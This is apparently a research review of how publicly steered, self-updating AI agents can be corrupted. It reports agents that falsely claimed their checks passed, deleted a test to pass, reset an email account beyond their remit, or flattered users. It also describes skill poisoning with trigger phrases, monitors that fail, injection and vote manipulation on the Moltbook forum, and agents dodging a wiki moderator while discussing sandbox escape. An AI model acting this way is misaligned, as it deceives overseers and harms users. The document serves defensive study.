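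Testing overall performance is a weaker check. SkillOpt rewrites a text skill after comparing an agent's answers with reference answers, and keeps the new version only if it scores higher on separate questions. Koh and colleagues falsified 30% of the training answers but did not alter the separate questions. In all three runs, the agent using the final skill gave the planted answer to all 200 test questions that contained a trigger phrase and to none of the 200 without it.

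A harmful edit can pass such a test when it is combined with a useful one. In a separate experiment, the harmful rule alone left the score at 0.170. A useful edit alone raised it to 0.373, and both together scored 0.378, so SkillOpt would have accepted the pair. Retesting the version without each edit in turn would show that the harmful one adds almost nothing to the score. Koh and colleagues suggest this check but haven't tested it. An agent that puts several changes into one commit has the same weakness.

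Adding checks doesn't always help. Ying and colleagues also tried a monitor that blocks risky actions while the agent works. Alone, it stopped the attack in all 15 SkillX tasks, but when combined with a review of new skills, it let the attack through in two. The review had removed some skills, and the system then chose others whose actions the monitor didn't detect. This evidence is weak because it comes from only 15 tasks.

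**Origin and quarantine.** An operator who discovers a hostile post could use a record of origins to find the memories and skills that came from it. Ying and colleagues recommend passing this record on to every skill derived from a source, so that removing the source triggers a review of those skills. yoyo's insights already carry such a record, but it could disappear when the daily job condenses them into themes. Keeping a list of sources beside each theme would preserve it with little work.

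Wu and colleagues' quarantine puts each new skill in a separate store, where the agent can't retrieve it until a trusted person has signed it. They prove that this stops infected copies from spreading through the library, provided that nobody can forge the signature and the reviewer doesn't sign an infected skill. Malicious skills already in the approved library can still do harm. The delay is a serious drawback for an agent that should improve by itself, because it can't use what it has learned until somebody has time to review it.

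**Human approval.** A person who has to approve every change will probably start approving by habit. It may work better to allow routine changes without approval and require consent only for those that remove a confirmation step, add a permission or change how the agent selects feedback. None of these studies tested this approach, and an attacker would try to make a harmful change look routine.

**Staged release.** An operator can first give a new version to a few users, or run it on a copy of the project. This should expose faults that appear in everyday use. If an agent completes only 36% of legitimate membership requests, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of five independent requests will fail (1 − 0.36⁵). But Koh and colleagues' planted rule never fired without its trigger, so a trial with ordinary users would not detect it.

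Slow drift is also hard to see if the operator compares each version only with the one before. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that becomes 1% less safe with each update. One update looks like noise, but after 50 only about 60% of the original safety remains (0.99⁵⁰). At eight sessions a day and one update per session, 50 updates take less than a week. An operator should therefore also compare the agent with a much older version.

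**Rollback.** The tests of EvoMAL and SkillJack showed that removing the source of an infection isn't enough if the agent has already made its own copies. Koh and colleagues removed the harmful rule itself, and the agent still answered 174 of 200 ordinary questions correctly, the same number as before. But they knew which rule to delete. In two of their three runs, the rule was in a protected section that SkillOpt's regular edits can't change, so the usual revisions would probably have left it there for some time.

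If nobody can find the faulty rule, the operator can restore an older version of the whole agent, including its memory. This is fairly simple for yoyo, whose commits preserve its history, but going back two weeks at three sessions a day would discard the work of 42 sessions. The original post also stays on the forum, so unless the operator hides it before restarting, the restored agent may read it and learn the same lesson again.

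## Observations of AI agents reading and answering one another in public

In the experiments on memory and skills, researchers chose what the agent read. On a public forum, other agents may write much of what an agent reads, and may also vote on it. Most evidence about this comes from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026.

### A forum that runs on a checklist

Moltbook looks like Reddit. Agents post in topic communities, comment, vote posts up or down, and collect karma, a running score for each account. People can watch, but they are supposed to take part only through an agent. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that Lin and colleagues tested.

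*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent joins Moltbook. Its owner installs a skill that tells the agent to download a checklist from Moltbook's server at set intervals and follow it. Agents were told to do this every four hours at first, and every 30 minutes from 5 February. The checklist takes the agent through recent posts and suggests commenting or posting. Because the agent downloads a fresh copy each time, anyone who can edit that one file can change what thousands of agents do next without needing any votes.

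Zerhoudi and colleagues compared activity before and after six changes to the site's instruction files. The table shows three of them.

| Change | What followed |
|---|---|
| Limits on posts, comments and new communities during an agent's first day | First-day actions fell by 88% |
| Ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the main community | Such posts fell by 83%, but their share of the community only from 40.5% to 35.7% |
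| New checklist: answer replies first, don't post just because time has passed, upvote what you enjoy | Posts fell by 48%; the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8% |

These comparisons have no control group, and the number of posts rose and fell for other reasons too. Agents wrote 17,616 posts a day after the new checklist, still more than the 12,176 a day in the week before 25 February, so part of the 48% drop may be the end of a surge. Moltbook's server may also have enforced the first-day limits, in which case the agents had no choice about following them.

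Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents carry out the steps on a checklist and ignore general advice. An older file had encouraged upvoting helpful posts, but few agents did. The rise from 4.4% to 4.8% is weak evidence for this conclusion, though, and comes from only four days of data.

### Who was voting

The security company Wiz examined Moltbook on 31 January, and its report *Hacking Moltbook* describes a database mistake that let anyone read all the data and edit any post. Moltbook advertised 1.5 million agents, but the database listed about 17,000 owners, or about 88 agents each. One person could register any number of agents, and the site had no way to check that an "agent" was a program. Moltbook fixed the database within about three hours of Wiz's first message.

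Zerhoudi and colleagues later inferred instead that there were no bot farms, because nearly all of the 106,916 X accounts they found linked to agent profiles had a single agent. But 71% of those X accounts had a default picture and no description, and the typical one had no followers. Someone who opened a new X account for each agent would leave the same pattern. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) looked directly for signs of common control, such as numbered names and identical posts, and found them in 3,734 of 27,269 agents, or 13.7%.

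Votes were also easy to fake. One account described a flaw in how the site handled simultaneous votes and published code to exploit it. The top post in Zhang and colleagues' nine days of data had 730,718 upvotes, about 27 for every agent in the data. The highest count in Zerhoudi and colleagues' larger collection is 7,858, so Moltbook had probably corrected the inflated totals by the time those data were collected. An agent that updated itself from the top posts in the first week would already have acted on the inflated totals.

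The inflated counts also weaken one of Zhang and colleagues' main results, that attack posts scored six times as high as normal ones (309 points against 51 on average). The four top posts, which they class as attacks, had 2.77 million points together. The detector flagged 15,915 posts and comments, so at an average of 309 points, the attack posts can't have received more than 4.9 million. The four top posts therefore account for more than half of the attack posts' points. The difference in comments, which a voting flaw can't inflate directly, was smaller, with 8.0 per attack post and 3.8 per normal post.

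Agents rarely downvoted anything. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, posts received 19,340 downvotes and 3.2 million upvotes, while 54% of posts and 97% of comments had no upvotes. The ten accounts that wrote the most toxic, manipulative or malicious text had 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. yoyo's project relies on voters to bury bad suggestions, which wouldn't work if they voted as these agents did.

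Upvotes from AI agents may not track interest the way people's upvotes do. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 4 million posts and found that upvotes rise less than proportionally with the size of the discussion, unlike on human forums.

### How much came from people

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to separate agents that acted on their own from agents that people had prompted. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person may prompt an agent at any time. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their mean. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classified the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1.0 as human-influenced. The rest were unclear.

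The method probably undercounts autonomous agents. An agent that wakes on schedule but posts in a random fraction p of its sessions scores √(1 − p), so it counts as autonomous only if it posts in more than three-quarters of them. A script that posts three times, one minute apart, every four hours scores 1.4, so it counts as human-influenced.

Zerhoudi and colleagues interpret uneven timing in the opposite way. Of the 100 most active accounts, 99 had irregular timing, but about a quarter of the intervals were under a second, which suggests automated scripts. Both interpretations can be true, because people write scripts and decide when to run them, and in neither case has an agent read a post and decided how to respond.

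Li got better evidence when Moltbook went offline for 44 hours after the security breach, because owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, so irregular accounts do seem to have had attentive owners. Li also traced six viral phenomena from the site, and none clearly began with an autonomous agent.

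An agent may have little freedom even when nobody prompts it. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook. Every 20 minutes, the agents worked through the same seven written steps. Each agent had about 400 sessions in a week.

The studies of Moltbook are good evidence of what an agent would encounter on such a forum, but much weaker evidence of what agents do without human intervention.

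### Alike without listening to each other

Agents on Moltbook wrote similar things but seem to have had little influence on one another. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that half of first comments arrived within 55 seconds and that 91% of authors never commented in their own threads. According to their classifier, 65% of comments did not support, dispute or rephrase the text they replied to, and 0.01% openly disagreed with it.

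Most exchanges were one-way. In Zhang and colleagues' data, only 4.1% of the 148,273 pairs of interacting agents had replied to each other. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), which covers 3.25 million posts up to 31 July, found that this pattern lasted beyond the first weeks.

Much of the copying was mechanical. Li cites an estimate that about a third of early messages repeated viral templates, and found that four accounts wrote 32% of comments in the period studied. In the largest community, 64% of posts were automated orders to create units of a cryptocurrency.

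Agents can also agree without copying, because many of them run on the same few models. If n votes all have correlation c with one another, they carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent votes. With 40 votes and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. None of these studies measured the correlation, but checking identities wouldn't reduce it. Forty honest owners whose agents run on the same model could cast 40 genuine votes that reflect little more than one opinion.

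### Instructions among ordinary posts

*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from Moltbook's first seventeen days. The model labelled 18.3% of them harmful. Most of these were "manipulative", the category on which human reviewers most often disagreed with the model. The 1.48% labelled malicious is a firmer figure because a security expert also reviewed those posts. At that rate, an agent that reads 50 randomly chosen posts has about a 53% chance of seeing at least one malicious post.

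Some malicious posts were meant to change agents permanently, for instance by getting them to install a skill from an unknown website. Others used fake system messages to make readers upvote a post or follow an account. This combines an injection with vote manipulation, since each agent that obeys makes the post more visible to other agents.

A few accounts produced much of this material. On 31 January, two accounts that probably had the same operator published 7,179 spam posts, 4,999 of them in one minute. Moltbook later added a test to keep out people and simple scripts, but a person could get around it by hand or with a language model. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) cites an assessment that found 506 injection attempts in the first 72 hours, most of them from one actor.

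Ordinary posts also contain instructions for agents. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that 18.4% of posts contained language that prompts action. Such language includes harmless advice, so filtering it all out would remove much of what agents might usefully learn.

It is much less clear how often agents obeyed. Zhang and colleagues sorted the responses to attack posts and found that 4.9% went along with the post, 7.5% warned about or reported it, and 17.0% discussed it philosophically. But an agent can agree in a comment and do nothing, or obey without commenting. 10a Labs measured only what agents were exposed to, not whether any agent changed its behaviour.

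### Does safety fade in a closed group?

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a group of agents can't keep improving itself, stay cut off from the outside world and remain safe all at once. It supports this with a theorem, an experiment and examples from Moltbook.

**The formal argument.** Let π\* be the ideal distribution of outputs by human safety standards, and let P(t) be the distribution of what the group produces in round t. Wang and colleagues measure the loss of safety by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

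D(π\* ‖ P(t)) = Σ π\*(z) log [π\*(z) / P(t)(z)]

The sum runs over all possible outputs z. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows when the group rarely produces outputs that the ideal calls for. The group is isolated if its next state, Θ(t+1), depends only on its current state, Θ(t). In that case, the information that the group holds about π\* can't increase:

I(π\*; Θ(t+1)) ≤ I(π\*; Θ(t))

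This allows the information to stay the same, so it doesn't prove that safety declines. The second part of the argument concerns rare behaviour. In each round, the agents train on N samples of their own output. A behaviour with probability p is missing from all N samples with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. For example, a behaviour that appears once in 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 samples. Wang and colleagues then assume that a behaviour becomes rarer, on average, when it and similar behaviours are missing from the training data.

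That is plausible, since an agent that hardly ever sees a certain kind of dangerous request could lose the habit of refusing it. But it is an assumption, and the theorem also needs some safe behaviour to have become rare already. The theorem describes conditions under which safety would erode, but it doesn't support the claim in the paper's subtitle that safety "always" vanishes.

An agent that reads posts by people isn't isolated, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem becomes more relevant as agents write a larger share of the posts, because less of the feedback comes from outside the group. Feedback from outsiders doesn't guarantee safety either, since some outsiders are attackers.

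Wang and colleagues ran two isolated systems for 20 rounds with Qwen3-8B, a small model. In one, an agent wrote questions for another to train on. In the other, agents talked with each other and stored summaries in memory. Both systems became easier to trick into harmful answers and less accurate on a test of truthfulness. In the system with training, attacks already drew seriously harmful answers at the start, with an average harm score of 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the score rose to 4.1.

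The system with memory resisted the attacks for longer but lost accuracy faster. That system is the closer match for agents like yoyo, whose weights stay fixed, and its loss of accuracy suggests that errors build up as agents summarise one another's claims. But the experiment had no comparison group with outside feedback, so it can't show that isolation caused the decline or that human comments would have prevented it.

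The Moltbook examples are Wang and colleagues' weakest evidence. They include agents elaborating on a religion about lobsters and adding details to a plan for destroying civilisation. Wang and colleagues treat the site as closed to people, which conflicts with what Wiz and Li found. They also selected the threads by hand, and the threads don't show whether any of the agents had updated themselves, since an agent can play along with a strange post without changing.

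### Agents that could edit their own instructions

In February 2026, *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, tested six OpenClaw agents that could make lasting changes to themselves. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual computer, an email account, a memory and access to a chat server with people and other agents. The agents could edit any of their files, including those holding their standing instructions. For two weeks, twenty researchers talked to them and tried to make them fail.

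The team documented eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who didn't own them, revealed private information, and passed unsafe practices and damaging claims about people to other agents. In one case, someone other than its owner asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so after that person approved a more drastic solution, it reset its email account and lost access to it.

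This is better evidence than Moltbook that unsafe behaviour can pass between agents, because the researchers had the agents' logs and knew who had written what. It doesn't show how often that happens, because the researchers were looking for examples and their set-up went against OpenClaw's advice not to give strangers direct access to an agent. People also started most of the agents' actions. Even when told to act on their own, the agents usually asked for detailed instructions, so an unattended loop between them might have stopped by itself.

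### Agents among human contributors

Agents on GitHub use the same channels as people. In March 2026, the maintainer of awesome-mcp-servers, a popular list of tools for AI agents, suspected that programs were writing many of the pull requests (proposals to change a project's files). Glama's *Open Source Has a Bot Problem* describes how the maintainer tested this by adding a note to the contribution guide that offered automated agents faster approval if they put three robot symbols in their pull request titles. In the next 24 hours, 21 of 40 new pull requests had the symbols.

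The maintainer guessed that bots wrote another eight, which would make 29 of 40, or about 70%, but nobody checked this. The count of 21 isn't exact either, since a person could have added the symbols to get faster approval. Popular lists attract people who want to promote their projects, so the share of bots is probably higher there than among bug reports to an ordinary project.

The note was a harmless prompt injection, and at least some agents followed it. Others were harder to distinguish from people. Some replied to review comments, and at least one created an account on another site and completed a technical check there. Some wrongly said their checks had passed.

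Agents may also change what people write. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports an experiment that mixed agents into groups of people. People were less willing to adopt wording they thought came from an AI, but as the share of agents grew, the group's wording became more uniform and the pressure on people to conform increased. Even if an operator removes all the agents' posts, the people's posts could therefore still reflect the agents' influence.

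An agent choosing between posts may favour those written by machines. In *AI–AI Bias* (2025), Laurito and colleagues gave language models pairs of descriptions of products, research papers and films, one written by a person and the other by a model. The models chose the machine-written version more often than human judges did, which suggests that better writing doesn't fully explain the preference. The models are now old and the descriptions weren't feature requests, but the result fits with Goyal and colleagues' finding that Reddit Answers favoured formal, directive writing over personal experience. An agent with these preferences could pass over a user's clumsy account of a real fault and choose a polished request that no user needs.

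### A wiki that became shared memory

Agents can start using a public page as a message board even if nobody set it up for them. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's posted 18,000 messages to a German wiki over six weeks, under 3,700 names. They shared test answers and discussed ways around their restrictions. According to a timeline by Willison, they noticed on 19 June that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and they began making backup copies with names starting with ZZZ. OpenAI called the incident a case of misalignment in a statement reported by Fortune (2026). Volunteers soon found more such sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

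The wiki worked like a memory stored outside the agents and beyond their operator's control. Resetting an agent would not have erased that memory, because the next agent could read the page and continue. But these agents apparently came from one developer's tests, and the reports don't say that they changed their own code, skills or weights.

### One complete loop

Suppose an agent suggests a feature on yoyo's project page from an ordinary account, and other agents upvote it. yoyo's script selects the suggestion, and yoyo builds the feature and saves a note that people like such features. yoyo then recommends similar features in a public discussion, where the other agents read the recommendation and make new suggestions. The table shows how much of this agent-to-agent loop researchers have observed.

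| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Agents post where other agents read | Observed on Moltbook, GitHub and the wiki |
| Other agents comment or repeat the text | Observed, though scripts and people produced an unknown share |
| Other agents vote for it on its merits | Inferred, since vote totals don't reveal why an account voted |
| A selection rule passes it to a self-updating agent | Follows from yoyo's published script, but nobody has documented a case with agents' votes |
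| The agent saves a lesson or changes its code | Observed in laboratory tests of memory and skills, but not measured on Moltbook |
| The changed agent posts differently | Observed in 2024 with an agent that rewrote its own earlier posts |
| Other agents learn from the new posts, and the cycle repeats | Inferred for public forums |

None of these studies followed one piece of text through the whole loop. Separate evidence for each link also doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. For that, as with the copied skills in EvoMAL, each post has to lead to more than one new post on average. If ten agents read each post, 5% of them save its advice and each of those repeats it in three posts, 100 posts lead to 150. With five readers per post, they lead to 75, and the advice dies out. On Moltbook, 60% of posts got no comments, which suggests that most advice there would have died out. However,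 mass posting or a place at the top of the page could give a few items far more readers.

An operator could test for a loop by having the agent publish a harmless suggestion containing an unusual phrase, then searching for that phrase in other agents' posts, in new issues and in the agent's own memory. If the phrase came back from accounts that had no other way of knowing it, the operator would have traced a route that a harmful suggestion could take. One Moltbook account tried a simpler version by hiding a request in a post for any agent that read it to reply with the word "pineapple" and its username.

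## Case reports of systems steered by the public

Several projects have let strangers choose their next change and have left a public record of the results, though no study has traced a whole agent-to-agent loop. The simplest of these projects contain no AI, so they show the effect of a voting rule by itself.

### The most votes wins

OpenChaos is a website that displays proposals to change its own code. People write the proposals as pull requests on GitHub, and the one with the most votes is merged, even if it changes the rules. Its maintainer started it on 5 January 2026 with a merge every Sunday. *What Happened When I Let the Internet Decide What Code Gets Merged* (Max, 2026) reports more than 70 pull requests in the first week, when the project reached the top of the programmers' forum Hacker News.

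Voters changed the site's update rules before they gave it anything new to do. The first winning proposal, with 903 votes, made thumbs-down votes count. The second, with a net score of 788, changed merging from weekly to daily. In Lin and colleagues' terms, both changes rewrote parts of f, the update procedure. One commenter in the Hacker News thread *Open Chaos* (stefanvdw1, 2026) remarked on how narrow the leading proposals were.

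Both changes weakened security. Downvotes reduce the number of fake accounts an attacker needs, and a daily merge leaves people less time to spot a bad proposal. OpenChaos also had no minimum score, as tumf (2026) points out in *From Twitch Plays Pokemon to Open Chaos*, so a fast enough schedule eventually merges proposals that hardly anyone asked for. When daily merging won, the proposal in fifth place had 108 net votes and was only days from being merged.

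One popular proposal, "Rewrite it in rust", promised to redo the site in another programming language, an old joke among programmers. It didn't build at first, yet it had 458 votes by the second merge. A contributor found the code half-finished and wrote a working version, which got 18 votes. Max concludes in *I let the internet vote on what code gets merged weekly* that democracy rewards memes over effort.

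The vote totals are hard to compare because the first version had collected more than 400 of its votes, many of them probably from Hacker News users, before the working version existed. Had both appeared on the same day, the gap might have been much smaller. An agent that read only the totals, 458 against 18, could not have told whether the gap came from a head start or a preference. The joke version did start to build during the second week, but conflicts with other changes then kept it out.

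### Thirty proposals and no votes

The easiest way to manipulate OpenChaos required no votes. The site read only the first 30 results from GitHub, so a batch of new pull requests pushed every older one off the ballot. One user demonstrated this by opening 30 identical pull requests. Max closed them as spam and took days to understand that they were a demonstration.

By the following Monday, the queue had grown past 40 legitimate proposals, and older ones, including the Rust rewrite, were hidden even though nobody was trying to hide them. Max fixed the limit without a vote, reasoning that people's ability to see the proposals shouldn't itself be put to a vote.

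yoyo's script may have the same weakness, since it fetches at most 15 issues before it counts any votes. If the list comes newest first, which is the default in GitHub's command-line tool, 15 new issues with the right label would hide everything older, however popular. Sorting by votes before applying the limit would fix this.

Within 48 hours of the launch, people were also discussing bots, and authors who might collect votes for one change and then swap in different code just before the merge. After the daily-merge proposal had attracted its votes, its author made a harmless swap of this kind, changing the merge time to suit Max. Authors can also edit GitHub issues, and yoyo reads the current text when its session starts, so votes for an earlier wording can count toward a later one. An operator could ignore votes cast before the latest edit.

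OpenChaos has always combined votes with other controls. Max repaired the vote counter, which showed 30 votes for a proposal that had 147. Max also closed 29 pull requests as spam and withdrew their own proposal when it was about to win. A later copy of the repository contains no Rust code. In that version, OpenChaos merges daily, disqualifies proposals that fail to build, skips those with merge conflicts, and lets the maintainer reject obvious malware.

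### ChaosBot voted away its own protection

A program called ChaosBot used the same approach in May 2017 with fewer safeguards. It automatically merged approved pull requests, restarted with the new code and had full administrative control of its server. In a later version, voting on each proposal lasted only two or three hours.

ChaosBot originally weighted each vote by the logarithm of the voter's follower count. If the base were ten, a person with 1,000 followers would have three votes and a person with one follower would have none. Fake accounts would therefore have needed followers, making them slightly more expensive. But voters accepted a proposal titled "For a true democracy all valid votes must be equal", according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / Chaosthebot/Chaos issues and pull requests*. The title suggests principle rather than an attack, but equal votes would still help anyone who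 later arrived with a batch of new accounts. Voters rejected a 24-hour voting window and a proposal on banning users.

Voters also accepted "Need more chaos", which replaced democracy with anarchy. That change crashed the server, so somebody reverted it. Later a single user took control through a merged pull request and voluntarily gave it back through another. According to the README, which also records these events, ChaosBot had "died" nine times, and a person had to restart it each time.

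ChaosBot's updates were lasting, and its voting rule let through two that could have ended public control. A crash prevented this in one case and a user's goodwill in the other. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / Chaosthebot / Chaos issue stats* reports 55 merged pull requests out of 103, and many were small repairs. The last code change was in January 2019.

### An AI agent that builds the winner

The Board is closer to a self-updating agent. People suggest features and vote, and twice a day an AI agent builds the leading suggestion and deploys it on the site. By early February 2026, The Board's *About the reset* listed 138 shipped suggestions and 91 abandoned ones. Every vote required a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out, and the site set daily limits on submissions.

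Public requests clearly improved parts of the system. The Board's *Shipped ideas* includes browser tests for every public page, accessibility tests, a searchable record of past suggestions and a fix for a function that always picked the first item instead of a random one. One request reported that the agent had stopped finishing its work and asked it to repair itself. Requests also addressed problems the agent had caused. After it compressed the navigation menu at one user's request, another user complained that the menu was close to unusable, and several more requests about it followed.

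A feature marked "shipped" doesn't always work. One entry is a request to mark failed features as failed, and it lists two. Another is a request to stop resetting votes after each deployment, but votes were still resetting in February, according to the site's own description.

The list also contains a loop that the public built. An early request told the agent to add something that made it happy whenever no suggestions were waiting. A later request replaced this with a set of random plans, and a third asked the agent to upvote the suggestions it generated from them. Of the 38 changes after the hundredth, 20 use the wording of these plans, including several "performance sprints for no reason" and repeated instructions to invent more plans.

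By then, few people may have been left to outvote the agent. In one late request, someone asked whether anybody was still there. When the queue was almost empty, the agent's single vote could be enough to win, and an operator watching only the number of shipped features would have seen steady progress.

The Board has a safeguard that yoyo could copy, a bare page called *Plaintext Feature Submission*. If an update breaks the main site, people can still submit and vote there, so they can ask for a repair. The agent is instructed to change the page only when voting requires it.

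In Jumble Ouro, a version of the social media program Jumble, an AI agent implements and merges the top issue every day with no human check. Cody, who announced it, set a minimum net score of five. Five fake votes would cost at most about ten dollars at sellers' prices for GitHub stars, so the minimum does more to filter out ideas with little support than to stop a determined attacker.

### yoyo's first months

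yoyo has a goal and test suite of its own, and it can decline what the public asks for. It grew very quickly. On its fourth day, liyuanhao (2026), in *My 200-line baby agent has one goal*, put the cost so far at about $12 and reported one session lost entirely because the model provider was overloaded.

| Day | Lines of code | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Over 1,500 | – |
| 19 | 20,100 | 854 |
| 33 | 39,339 | 1,610 |
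| 50 | Nearly 50,000 | – |
| 107 | About 101,000 | Over 3,800 |

Code size is a poor measure of progress. On Day 22, for example, yoyo deleted more than 3,000 lines of duplicate code that it had left behind earlier that day.

yoyo's worst failure came from one of its own tests, not from an outsider. The test ran Git's revert command on the real project, so testing a change removed it. From Day 42 to Day 44, yoyo repeatedly committed working code, saw it undone and put it back. One session produced thirty commits and no lasting change. yoyo first blamed unreliable tests, then something in the surrounding scripts. When it found the cause, it deleted the test and then blocked tests from running such commands in the project's main folder.

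This happened in yoyo's tests, which look like a safeguard. yoyo writes the tests itself, and they help determine which updates are kept, so a bad test changes f. A hostile request for a new test could also change f, and reviewers might inspect it less carefully than a request for a new feature.

#### Where its work came from

The journal entries often include an issue number but not who opened the issue, so readers can't separate public requests exactly from yoyo's own ideas. From Day 17 to Day 50, outside users or "the community" are credited for finished work on six of 34 days, but the true number may be higher. Most of the other entries describe reorganising code, catching up with rival products or working through yoyo's own backlog.

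Around Day 24, yoyo repeatedly ended its entries by promising to deal with community issues next, then did something else. Such delays limit the effect of fake votes, but they also make honest users wait.

When yoyo did act on public feedback, it fixed problems it had missed on its own. After the first public release, a user reported that the model couldn't see attached images. yoyo had tested image encoding but had never sent an encoded image to a model, so every test passed. It fixed the fault within two days of the release. On Day 30 it fixed several more reported bugs, including a permission prompt hidden behind a progress animation. The headline change in yologdev's release notes for Days 87 to 132 addressed an issue about having to keep telling yoyo to continue.

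The most useful contribution may have been a correction. yoyo had built a system of time limits because it believed that its hourly timer was killing sessions halfway through. On Day 40 a person pointed out that the cancelled runs had never started any work. yoyo checked the logs, agreed and closed the issue. Its own tests could not have revealed the mistake, because the time limits worked even though the reason for building them was wrong.

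Public feedback also missed many problems. Until Day 48, a new user who typed "yoyo help" at the command line got no response. The program had been public for about a month by then, and according to the journal, yoyo found the problem through its own review rather than from a complaint.

#### Attempts to manipulate it

The journal entries for Days 17 to 50 describe no attempt to manipulate yoyo. This is weak evidence that nobody tried, since yoyo could record only the attempts it noticed. When an issue on shortening tool output apparently called for an external program, yoyo implemented the idea without the program. This is a good habit in case somebody uses an issue to promote a package.

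Money influenced yoyo more visibly than votes did. One stranger gave $200 and another $1,000, and yoyo wrote at length about trying to deserve the money. Nothing in the journal shows that either sponsor got a particular change in return.

yoyo's commits let anyone check when a line appeared, which wasn't possible in the case of MJ Rathbun, an agent running on OpenClaw. In February 2026 it published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. The volunteer's account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, quotes OpenClaw's default personality file, which tells an agent to update the file as it learns who it is. The operator later found lines in it about not standing down, couldn't tell which version had added them, and assumed that contact with Moltbook was responsible. If so, this is a case of a public forum changing an agent that then harmed a stranger. But it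 is the guess of someone who had kept no record and had a reason to blame the forum.

### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for young adults, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Anyone could talk to it, and Microsoft had advertised that it would get smarter through conversation. Within a day it was publicly posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

Two days after Tay's launch, Peter Lee, then a Microsoft vice president, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction*. He blamed a coordinated attack in which a subset of users exploited a vulnerability that he didn't describe. Microsoft had built filters and tested Tay with varied groups of people, but overlooked this kind of attack.

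That omission leaves open whether Tay learned anything. Press reports at the time traced many of the worst messages to a function that repeated whatever a user told it to. Tay could produce those messages from the text it had just read, without any lasting update. Others were replies to ordinary questions, and could have come from something Tay had stored or from its original training data. Microsoft's account doesn't establish that the public can corrupt a learning system, though people often cite Tay as proof of this.

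Lee also mentioned XiaoIce, Microsoft's earlier chatbot in China, which about 40 million people were using without similar trouble. Although the two systems were comparable, XiaoIce got much less attention because nothing went wrong. It had a different public on different platforms, so its record can't show what would have prevented Tay's failure.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI provides the clearest case of a lasting update that drew on public approval. On 25 April 2025 it released a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April, and the next day it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

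OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The ratings came from ordinary users acting independently, as in the experiments on learning from ratings.

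The same update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the thumbs data may not have been the only cause. OpenAI's early view was that each change had looked good alone but that together they may have caused the problem. OpenAI didn't publish a version trained without the thumbs data, which outsiders would need to measure how much that data contributed.

OpenAI was misled by user approval a second time when it decided whether to release the update. The update did well on the usual automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the update because of the good results, a decision it later called wrong. A self-updating agent that both learned from votes and used votes to check the result would miss the same problem, and it would have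 no expert testers to notice it.

Users' complaints then helped expose the flattery their ratings had encouraged. A person can enjoy one flattering answer but object after a weekend of them, so an operator should probably give written complaints about a pattern more weight than reactions to single answers.

### Grok

xAI's chatbot Grok answers questions on X, formerly Twitter. On 21 June 2025 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, asked X users to reply with "divisive facts" for training Grok, meaning things that were politically incorrect but true. Anyone with an account could offer material. xAI didn't publish which replies it used, if any, so the request shows that a company was willing to open its training data to a crowd, not that the crowd changed the model.

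On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Users noticed at once, and xAI deleted posts and switched off the bot's replies that afternoon.

Four days later, xAI blamed a change, live for 16 hours, to the software around the language model. Old code had brought back instructions for Grok to match the tone and context of a post and reply engagingly, like a human. Another line told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct. According to xAI, Grok then prioritized earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, over responding responsibly. xAI removed the code and promised to publish Grok's new instructions.

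According to this explanation, the public steered what Grok wrote but didn't update Grok itself. The hateful threads affected its replies only while it was reading them, whereas xAI made the change that lasted 16 hours. xAI ran tests to find which lines were responsible, but outsiders couldn't repeat them under the same conditions. The explanation also shifts attention towards users, although xAI wrote the instruction telling Grok to imitate them.

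The episode remained on the web after xAI removed the code. On 15 July xAI reported that its new model, Grok 4, had been searching online when people asked for its surname, and had found the viral "MechaHitler" meme. The meme came from an earlier version's output, which Grok 4 treated as information about itself. If an agent writes what it finds into memory, a search like this could turn a one-day failure into a lasting one.

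### What gets reported

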